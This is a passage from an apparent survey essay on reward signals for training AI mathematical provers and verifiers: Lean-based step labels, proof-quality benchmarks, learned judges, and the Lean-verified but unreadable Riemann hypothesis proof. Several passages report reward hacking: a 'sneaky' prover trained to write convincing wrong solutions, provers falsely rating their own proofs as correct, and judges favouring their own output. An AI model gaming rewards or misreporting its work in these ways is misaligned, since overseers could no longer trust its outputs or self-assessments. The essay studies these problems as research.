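Suppose a model has to prove C from three facts: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. It first derives B from A and "A implies B", which is valid. It then derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 checks this second step by searching for a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. It finds one, with B true and C false, so the step is invalid. Because C does follow from the original facts, a check based on sampled continuations could easily have accepted the step.

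FoVer trained reward models on formal solutions but tested them on solutions in ordinary language. It measured the probability that a reward model scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, which would be 50% by guessing. On ProcessBench, training on FoVer's data raised this probability from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model.

Those gains are relative to untrained models. The comparison with PRM800K's human labels used six benchmarks outside mathematics, where the reward model chose among seven solutions. The Qwen model trained on FoVer's data averaged 64.9%, compared with 62.7% for the PRM800K model and 64.0% for an untrained one. This is a weak test of the labels because PRM800K covers only mathematics and its reward model started from a version of Qwen that specialises in mathematics.

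Training on formal labels can also make a model too strict. In one solution, a model solving for a whole number x rounded an upper limit of 5.444… to 5.44. The missing digits didn't matter to the problem, but FoVer's Llama model lowered the step's score from 1.00 to 0.68.

### How LeanPRM labels ordinary proofs

FoVer's training solutions are entirely formal. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used a two-stage method to label proofs in ordinary language with Lean. Such proofs have no final answer to check.

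In the first stage, a language model gets a theorem already stated in Lean. It writes a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching line of Lean. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs. The team never showed it Lean's response, because it would then have repaired the mistakes they wanted to collect.

In the second stage, Lean runs the formal lines. If they all compile and another language model call confirms that the sentences match them, every step is labeled "correct". If a line fails, the language model classifies the cause as either the mathematics or only the Lean syntax. It may try once to repair the syntax. Otherwise, the failing step and all later ones are labeled "incorrect". The reward model trains only on the sentences and their labels.

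One theorem in the dataset says that, for any k of at least 2 and any N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the kth powers of its own divisors. The model's attempt fails:

| Step | Content | Lean line | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix any N | `intro N` | Correct |
| 2 | Try n = 1 | `use 1` | Correct |
| 3 | Split the goal into "n is greater than N" and "n divides the sum" | `constructor` | Correct |
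| 4 | Try to show that 1 is greater than N | `exact absurd rfl (by decide)` | Incorrect |
| 5 | 1 divides the sum, which is also 1 | `simp [Nat.divisors_one]` | Incorrect |

A human annotator might well mark step 2 as the error, since 1 can't exceed an arbitrary N. Lean accepts it, just as it accepted `use m + m` in the even-number example. Step 5 is true but comes after the failure. The wording of step 4 also reveals the label, because it describes the step as the weak point of the construction. The team removed proofs whose failing step included phrases such as "does not follow" that pointed out the error, but this one remained.

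The finished dataset has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation.

### Lean labels against PRM800K

To compare Lean's labels with human ones, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One learned from LeanPRM and the other from PRM800K. Each copy reasoned about a solution, labelled every step and gave an overall verdict, and GRPO rewarded it for matching the dataset:

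r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. In the proof above, a model that flags only step 5 has an R_step of 1 × ½ and gets the verdict right, so its reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. If it approves everything, its reward is 0. For a sound proof, R_step is 1 only if the model approves every step.

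Both copies had the same settings and 500 updates. The last row of the table shows a third copy, which learned to solve problems and was rewarded based on final answers.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Lean labels (LeanPRM) | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
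| Solving, with final answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |

The LeanPRM-Bench column gives the percentage of 200 held-out proofs on which a model labelled every step correctly. This test favours training on Lean labels, because the same method and Claude models produced both the labels and the test. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are more informative because people judged the solutions in both. On these, training on Lean labels brought the model more than nine points closer to human verdicts than training on human labels did.

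Human labels worked better on ProcessBench, where Lean labels improved the untrained model by less than a point. This may be partly because ProcessBench has short solutions like those in PRM800K. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suspect that different standards contributed, since Lean rejects an unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Consistent with this, the model flagged errors too early in 158, then 236, then 379 cases over a longer training run. However, the training data changed during that run, and nobody has checked whether the early flags were reasonable.

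A larger model, with 8 billion parameters, gained less on some tests. Training on Lean labels raised its score from 45.7 to 75.0 on LeanPRM-Bench but left its scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench almost unchanged. On IMO-GradingBench, prompting a leading model without training on either set of labels gave better results than training on them, with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring 85.4.

The team then tested whether the reward models could choose correct proofs. IMO-GradingBench has about 33 human-graded proofs for each of its 30 olympiad problems. With 16 proofs to choose from, the model trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on PRM800K and 32.4% for a random choice. The Lean-trained model's gain over chance is about one problem in 30. The PRM800K model did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of the proofs, although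 only 30% were correct.

The datasets differed in more than their labels, so these results don't show that Lean's labels are better than people's. PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with final answers, while LeanPRM and the tests on which it did best consist mostly of proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the labels from that of training on proofs. Repetition differed too, because 500 training updates went through the LeanPRM proofs about three times but covered fewer than half of the PRM800K solutions.

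A fair test would need both human and Lean-based labels for the same proofs. If people took 2.5 hours per proof, as they did for Hard2Verify, labelling LeanPRM's 10,264 training proofs would take more than 25,000 hours. Labels from an LLM judge would cost far less than human labels and could at least show how much Lean contributes.

### How often are LeanPRM's labels wrong?

A Lean line can fail even when its sentence is sound. In one attempt, the model used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but named the library theorem in a form Mathlib didn't accept. Lean rejected the line, so the sentence was labeled "incorrect".

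To find out how common this was, the team gave Claude Opus 5 100 proofs without their labels, and it returned a usable answer for 99. It found an error in only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct, so the positive labels were dependable. It found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect, so more than 40% of the negative labels looked wrong.

These proofs came from the pool before the final filtering. A further audit of 30 failing steps for each type of error found that many of the false rejections were steps recorded as failing because of a misuse of Lean, such as a wrong theorem name. The judge considered 77% to 93% of these steps sound. The team removed all proofs of this type, about a third of the incorrect ones.

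The filter can't have removed every false rejection. For each of the two most common mathematical errors, the judge still considered 13 of the 30 steps sound, and those proofs stayed in the dataset. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these are Lean failures that the classifying model mistook for mathematical ones. The judge could also have missed real errors, and it belongs to the same family of models that wrote the proofs. Even so, the kernel's exactness about Lean code clearly doesn't extend to the sentences, because the accuracy of the label depends on whether the code and the sentence fail for the same reason.

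The model improved despite these errors, which fits the earlier evidence that training can tolerate many false rejections.

### Training the reasoner itself

None of the experiments with Lean, Isabelle or PRM800K since 2023 shows which labels would train a better policy. The last row of the LeanPRM table reports a copy of a small model that was trained on final answers. Its success on its own validation problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ability to judge proofs stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that judging and solving are fairly separate skills in a small model.

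A reward model can also fall behind the policy it trains. Before reinforcement learning, using the Math-Shepherd reward model to choose among a Mistral model's solutions to MATH problems gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the majority vote did better, at 42.3% compared with 41.1%. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias and reward hacking among the risks of process reward models.

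Step rewards can still help. Wang and colleagues trained the Mistral policy in several ways and measured its accuracy with a single attempt per problem:

| Further training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Process reward model, labels from continuations | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Both reward models learned from automated labels, so this experiment compares step labels with outcome labels, without human annotation. *ScalePRM* (2025) likewise compares a learned step-by-step reward with a check against the reference answer. In *RLAnything* (2026), a computer-use policy learned more from a reward model's step scores than from scripts that check whether a task is finished. That paper calls the scripts "human-labeled" because people wrote them, but no annotator judged the policy's actions.

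For formal proofs, Kim and Yun's tactic rewards improved a policy slightly, again without human labels for comparison. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using their reward models to train provers but have not yet done so. DeepSeekMath-V2 similarly trains a prover against a learned proof verifier.

In 2022, DeepMind trained the same policy with human step labels and with automated checks, and found little difference on grade-school problems. This remains the closest experiment to a direct test, but it did not equalize the cost of the two signals. A search found no study that trained the same policy on each signal at equal cost.

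A study comparing the two on equal budgets would have to decide what to buy with each. At the prices given earlier, $10,000 would pay for verdicts on 1,000 competition proofs, step labels on 40 difficult ones, or 5 to 50 new tasks with automated graders. For problems that already have published answers, automated checking would cost almost nothing to set up, so nearly the whole budget could go to computing.

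## What does a verdict of "correct" leave out?

Nearly all the experiments so far count right answers, sound proofs or accurate labels. Mathematicians also want a proof to be clear, to show why its steps are natural and to give them ideas they can use elsewhere. These qualities beyond correctness make up a proof's informal quality. Rewarding correctness might be enough if the most reliable models also wrote the clearest proofs, so it matters how closely correctness and informal quality are correlated.

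### From solving to understanding

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without helping mathematics.

| Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve open problems | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody understands a verified proof, including the people who prompted the AI |
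| Also communicate them clearly | Other mathematicians don't take up the result in their own work |
| Also have the community digest and accept them | The result never enters the standard theory that students learn |
| Also incorporate them into the theory of the field | (Tao's final version) |

A proof checker handles verification, provided the formal statement is right, but the goals that come after verification all need readers. Tao calls the last of these canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, look for the right proof to replace the first one, and connect the result to neighbouring ones. He considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. He also points out that AI models owe much of their success to it, because they learned from the theories it produced.

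Tao finds that current AI exposition is almost flawless in grammar, but often gives too much space to trivial steps and too little to new ones, and fails to relate the result to earlier work. However, in the second round of First Proof, an independent test on ten unpublished research problems, expert referees judged both correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one AI system wrote a solution that they considered essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

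Tao expects AI exposition to improve but warns that it can be over-optimized. When people write up a proof, the hard parts usually leave traces, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. These traces, which he calls natural friction, show readers where to slow down. A text that makes every step look equally easy is pleasant to read but hard to learn from. As a young mathematician, Tao covered a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This is only one mathematician's experience, but it suggests that rewarding smooth writing could make proofs less instructive.

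His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof checker has accepted it. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) describes a more basic duty of telling readers which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Lean's verdict doesn't include that information.

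### Do accurate models write better proofs?

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built ProofRank, a benchmark for comparing proofs that are already correct. It has 382 competition problems with known final answers, and models must write a full proof for each. A proof enters the comparison only if its answer is right and an LLM judge finds the argument complete. The team checked this filter on 200 solutions and found it 93.5% accurate.

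ProofRank uses five proxies for quality:

- **Conciseness:** how little of the text a reader could do without.
- **Computational ease:** how far the proof avoids long calculations and case checking.
- **Cognitive simplicity:** how easy the argument is to follow.
- **Diversity:** how many different methods a model uses in four attempts at a problem.
- **Adaptivity:** how often a model can give a correct proof by a method that the user requests.

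Length alone would be a poor measure of conciseness, because some theorems need long proofs. The team therefore asks a strong reasoning model to shorten each proof p as much as it can without changing the logic. If p̃ is the shortened version and the bars count English words, the proof's compressibility is

C(p) = |p| / |p̃|

A 700-word proof that can be cut to 200 words has a compressibility of 3.5, which is the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A long proof with nothing to cut has a compressibility of 1. When two models solve the same problem, the proof with the lower value is judged better if the difference is more than 10% of the higher value. A proof with a value of 1.4 would beat one with 3.5 but tie with one at 1.3.

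The team turns wins into ratings, scaled so that a model rated 400 points above another would win about 73% of their comparisons. The table shows five of the 13 main models.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 |
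| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 |

Qwen3.5-397B solves half as many problems as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its correct proofs are more concise and need less calculation. Across the models, four of the five proxies have a rank correlation with accuracy of only 0.2 to 0.4. The fifth, adaptivity, reaches 0.89, mainly because an attempt counts as a success only if the proof is correct.

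These correlations are uncertain. With 13 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 could come from a true value anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.8. The three most accurate models also share the top ratings on four of the five proxies. So accuracy is a poor guide to how a particular model writes, but ProofRank gives no sign that more accurate models write worse.

Petrov and colleagues say that adaptivity is the only proxy for which higher is always better, because an expert may want a short proof and a student a detailed one. Compressibility could even penalise the apologetic remarks and stories of false starts that Tao values. A model asked to keep only the logic would delete them, so a proof that included them would score worse.

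Asking a model for a different style can lower its accuracy. A strong request for brevity raised the median model's conciseness rating by 1,114 points but lowered median accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, because models left out important steps or asserted them without proof. A milder request achieved 57% of the conciseness gain with half the loss in accuracy. Requests for an easier argument or lighter calculation typically lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

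### How models build on earlier results

Proofs can differ in method as much as in wording. In ProofRank, 24% of the correct model-written solutions used an approach that the team hadn't found in its collection of human solutions. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied such differences systematically using Euclid's *Elements*, whose 465 propositions build on one another.

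For each proposition in Euclid, a model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. It then wrote a proof and listed everything it had used. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. Li and colleagues compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition. They measured the similarity of two proofs as the number of sources both cite divided by the number that either cites. Similarity averaged about 0.68 between two Opus runs but only 0.37 between Opus and Heath's edition.

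They also measured how far back each citation reaches. When Proposition 4 of Book IV cites Proposition 16 of Book III, the distance is 25, because Book III has 37 propositions. The average distance was 111.2 for Opus and 86.3 for the human proofs, with medians of 61 and 38. Part of the gap arises because about 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates or common notions (Euclid's general axioms), compared with 13% in Heath's edition. But Opus still reached further back when the team counted only citations of propositions.

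Proposition 18 of Book V, on proportions, is an extreme case. The human proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier theorems from the same book. The AI proof verifies the claim directly from the definition of proportion, so the two proofs share no citations. Li and colleagues call this habit "building from the ground up". When they told GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions, its citations hardly changed.

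Some of the difference probably arises because Heath's edition leaves many uses of definitions and postulates implicit, while the models had instructions to list everything. Li and colleagues suggest that longer citation distances make proofs harder to read, but they didn't test this on readers. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in Heath's edition.

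Lean would accept either style. But neither ProofRank nor the Euclid study compares the same model before and after training, so they can't show whether rewards for correctness produced these habits.

### What happens when only correctness counts

Under the GRPO formula, a correctness reward can change a model's style without measuring it. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem are clear and half are obscure. If both kinds succeed equally often, each has an average advantage of zero, and training favours neither. But if obscure attempts succeed 50% of the time and clear ones 40%, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Obscure attempts then have an average advantage of about +0.10 and clear ones about −0.10, so the model's writing becomes more obscure. If clear attempts succeeded more often, the same reward would make the writing clearer.

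DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning. Its base model had learned from text in both languages, and its reward did not depend on which one it used. When training R1, the DeepSeek team added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered R1's results.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but people with limited time became worse at judging whether its solutions were correct.

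The researchers then trained the model in a game against a smaller one, called the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a helpful role and with wrong ones when it played a sneaky role. The verifier learned from the sneaky solutions and became harder to fool over successive rounds.

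As the game went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the reward came from the verifier rather than a person. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also produced more convincing errors. The helpful model was less accurate than the one trained only on right answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. Legibility here means that a reader can check the solution. This is narrower than informal quality, because a solution can be easy to check and still give no insight into why the result is true.

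More recently, Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined the long reasoning that 14 models write before they answer. All but the Claude models often wrote reasoning that was hard to follow and then gave a readable final answer. A clear final proof is therefore weak evidence that anyone could follow how the model found it. When Jose kept only the legible parts of the reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts contributed to the answers. But in repeated attempts at the same question, less legible reasoning was no more likely to be right, which doesn't support the idea that illegibility itself helps a model reason.

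### Tests and maintainers

In software, too, a change can pass every test and still be unwanted in the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

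Maintainers also reject some good work. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had accepted, they approved only 68%. The estimate of one half is already adjusted for this.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were poor code, while others broke something else or failed to repair the original fault. Better tests could catch more of those failures, but they can't easily judge whether code will be easy to understand and maintain. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their changes after a review. The share rejected could be quite different for current models that can respond to comments.

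### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, became the clearest case of a proof that people could verify before they could explain it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with Claude, on 20 November 2026. Apart from a four-page announcement, it consisted entirely of Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of those files contained comments.

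A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, whose four questions had guided the checks, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three results announced the same day by how well people had digested them. A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, with a human-readable proof. A related result about the Navier–Stokes equations came second because its general strategy was clear but the paper still needed proper writing. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. All three had proofs in Lean, so a proof checker's verdict wouldn't have distinguished them.

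A reward based on Lean's verdict wouldn't separate different versions of the Riemann proof either. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives their lengths as about 76,000 lines for the compact edition and 300,000 for the readable one, and reports that the compact edition passed every check. The readable edition is longer partly because its structure is clearer, and it comes with extensive documentation and a guide for readers. The original and both rewrites would all receive a reward of 1, although a mathematician who wanted to learn from the proof would strongly prefer the readable edition.

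The original's length is also a poor guide to how long AI proofs have to be. Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and admitted he had made the proof long on purpose. The real figure was about 60,000 pages. Still, much of the excess was hard to remove mechanically. Jay describes a volunteer project that tried to delete all the code the final theorems didn't use. It could cut only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled. The large reduction came from rewriting the argument.

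People began explaining the proof almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of that estimate. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of three AI systems. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by 1 December hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about it.

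These explanations covered the familiar parts of the proof more fully than the hard one. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean code contains a proof of the whole theorem, so these gaps don't put its truth in doubt, but mathematicians probably have the most to learn from the missing parts.

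Some critics think such a result shouldn't count as a proof yet. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. Benjamin Friedman, in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians learn by questioning a claim until they have convinced themselves, and that a certificate doesn't replace that work. Both arguments concern what a proof is for. Neither gives a reason to think the theorem is false, so a person could accept them and still use Lean's verdict as a reward for correctness.

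A Lean proof can also give false confidence in the accompanying text. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Even if the formal statement matches the theorem, Lean's verdict is then no evidence that the written argument is sound.

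### Can explanation come later?

Defenders of automated signals can reply that correctness has to come first and that exposition can follow. ProofRank supports the first claim. When Petrov and colleagues stopped filtering out incorrect solutions, the ratings of weak models rose because their wrong arguments were often short and simple. Step-3.5-Flash, which solves about a third of the problems, gained 326 points for computational ease. A reward for elegance alone would therefore have favoured incorrect solutions that were short and simple.

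On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's unreadable code in a day, while months of careful human reading hadn't settled whether Masullo's draft was right.

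Verification can also help the people who write explanations. Rubinstein and Holtz could work out how the theorem follows from a difficult bound without worrying that the bound might be false. Someone other than the original author can write the explanation. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier proof by Alpöge, who agreed that his write-up was poor. Phillip Engel, an expert in the field, wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

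But the Riemann hypothesis is the problem most likely to attract such volunteers. OpenAI's October release had 722 papers on far less famous questions. Tao notes that a website for Paul Erdős's problems already holds dozens of AI-written proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. He expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can write readable accounts of them, and readable papers to accumulate faster than referees can read them. The low price of a Lean check does not cover the human work needed to turn a verified result into shared knowledge.

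Some information may also be lost if a proof is explained later. Authors can help readers by describing their insights and false starts, but current AI tools reveal little about how they found a proof. Tao points out that Alpöge can at least answer questions about the Riemann proof. A company that publishes hundreds of results without a named mathematician may have nobody who can answer questions about them.

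A model trained first on correctness rewards alone may acquire habits that developers then have to remove, as DeepSeek did with language mixing. Developers could instead score quality during the same training run and still put correctness first by scoring only correct attempts, just as ProofRank compares only correct proofs. Incorrect attempts would then receive no reward, however elegant they were, and a clear correct proof would receive more than an obscure one.

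## Can informal quality be made into a reward?

To reward rigour or clarity during training, developers need something that can read ordinary mathematical prose hundreds of thousands of times. People are too slow, and a proof checker can't read prose. Most researchers therefore use a language model as the judge and rely on people to teach or test it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole training run that used this approach. DeepSeek first trained a model to grade proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes proofs.

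### How DeepSeek turned grades into a reward

The team collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring olympiads, team selection tests and recent problems that ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample:

- **1:** the proof is complete and rigorous, with every step clearly justified.
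- **0.5:** the logic is sound overall, but there are minor errors or omitted details.
- **0:** the proof has fatal errors or critical gaps.

The paper doesn't say how many proofs the experts scored, so the size of the human contribution is unknown.

The grading model, called the verifier, reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the verifier earns 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format. A verifier can still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while listing faults that don't exist. The experts therefore also scored some of the verifier's written criticisms, and the team used those scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured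 by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the verifier's scores.

The verifier then provides the reward for the model that writes proofs, the prover. After each proof, the prover also has to assess its own work. Its reward, again provided the format is right, is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) R_meta

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the prover gives its own proof, and R_meta is the quality of the self-assessment. The table shows the highest possible reward in each case, when R_meta is 1.

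| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that admits failure can earn 0.24, while one that falsely claims success earns nothing. The team added this term because earlier provers tended to call their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. But a prover doesn't need to be very confident for claiming success to be the better choice. Suppose a proof is either perfect, with probability P, or worthless. If R_meta is the same either way, claiming a perfect score earns 0.24P on average from the second term and admitting failure earns 0.24(1 − P), so the claim earns more whenever P exceeds one half.

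### Labels without graders

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. The team first gave the experts the verifier's lists of possible faults. Checking a reported fault turned out to be easier than finding one, so the team automated the whole procedure:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the majority determines whether the fault is real.
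3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to an expert or is discarded.

This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

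Repeated analysis helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 5% chance of catching an error, independently of the others, 64 analyses will catch it at least once about 96% of the time. More analyses don't help with an error the verifier can never detect. In that case, the procedure labels the flawed proof 1, and the next verifier learns from that label as if an expert had approved the proof.

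### What the experts found

For the hardest problems, the team started with a pool of 64 candidate proofs and had the model analyse each one 64 times. The model then used those analyses to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 Chinese olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results would have earned gold medals. On the 2024 Putnam, the model scored 118 points out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

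The experts' grades are good evidence that a learned judge can train a model to write rigorous contest proofs. The results on the team's own 91 test problems are weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's verifier graded those proofs. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the long search, or compare the automatic labels with continued human grading.

### Two judges that have not trained a prover

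Yang and colleagues trained their judge, ProofVerifier, mostly on labels from language models, with people auditing samples. ProofVerifier reasons about a proof at length and ends with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Its reward depends only on the verdict, so a model that guesses is rewarded about half the time, even if its reasoning is poor.

This caused two problems. Early in training, the model approved proofs too readily, and its approvals were short because it had to explain a fault only when it rejected a proof. Standard GRPO gives each response about the same total weight, so each token in a short response counts for more, and training reinforced the hasty approvals. Giving every token equal weight instead made responses longer and more repetitive, so the team mixed the two schemes. If one response has 200 tokens and another has 1,800, the shorter one gets 50% of the weight under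 standard GRPO, 10% under equal token weighting and 34% under the mixture.

The second problem was garbled reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict. Once training had rewarded some of it, the model could collapse within 5 to 10 steps. The team used another language model to detect repetition, loops and abrupt conclusions, and withheld the reward from any response it flagged. This second model flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of responses in one stretch of training and was about 96% accurate in manual checks.

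Two people labelled each of the 238 proofs used to test ProofVerifier. The smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, judged 76.8% of them correctly. The paper's results for each type of error imply that it caught about 57% of the flawed proofs, up from 44% before training. It must then have approved about 90% of the sound proofs, which gives a J of roughly 0.47 in the noise model.

Yang and colleagues also compared this version with OPC-R1-8B, a judge trained from the same base model but on about 3,000 proofs labelled entirely by people. Each judge did better on the test from its own project. ProofVerifier scored 76.8% against 64.6% on its team's test, while OPC-R1-8B scored 82.0% against 75.7% on the other. ProofVerifier has the higher average, but each judge seems to have learned its makers' standards along with the mathematics.

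Ma and colleagues built their judge, ProofGrader, from OpenAI's o3 without further training. They gave o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, ran it five times and took the median mark. People supplied the reference solutions and the expert grades used to test the system. A language model wrote the marking schemes, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. On a scale from 0 to 7, ProofGrader's marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. They were within one point of the experts' marks 77.7% of the time, while two experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

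The marking scheme made a large difference. In single runs without a scheme or a reference solution, o3 was off by 1.68 points on average and tended to mark too generously, especially on poor proofs. Some judges also favoured their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own by 1.42 points but was almost unbiased on o3's.

Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader by having it choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choices and 2.48 for those of a judge that could mark proofs only as "correct" or "incorrect". This is promising, but choosing among 16 finished proofs gives little opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes. ProofGrader sometimes gave credit to solutions that copied the structure of the marking scheme or used advanced methods, even when their central claims were false. A model trained on its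 marks could learn to produce such solutions.

Neither team has trained a prover with its judge. Ma and colleagues also say that ProofGrader assesses only correctness, not readability, clarity or elegance.

### Rewards from written criteria

Researchers who want to reward several qualities at once often use a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and third gets a reward of 0.7.

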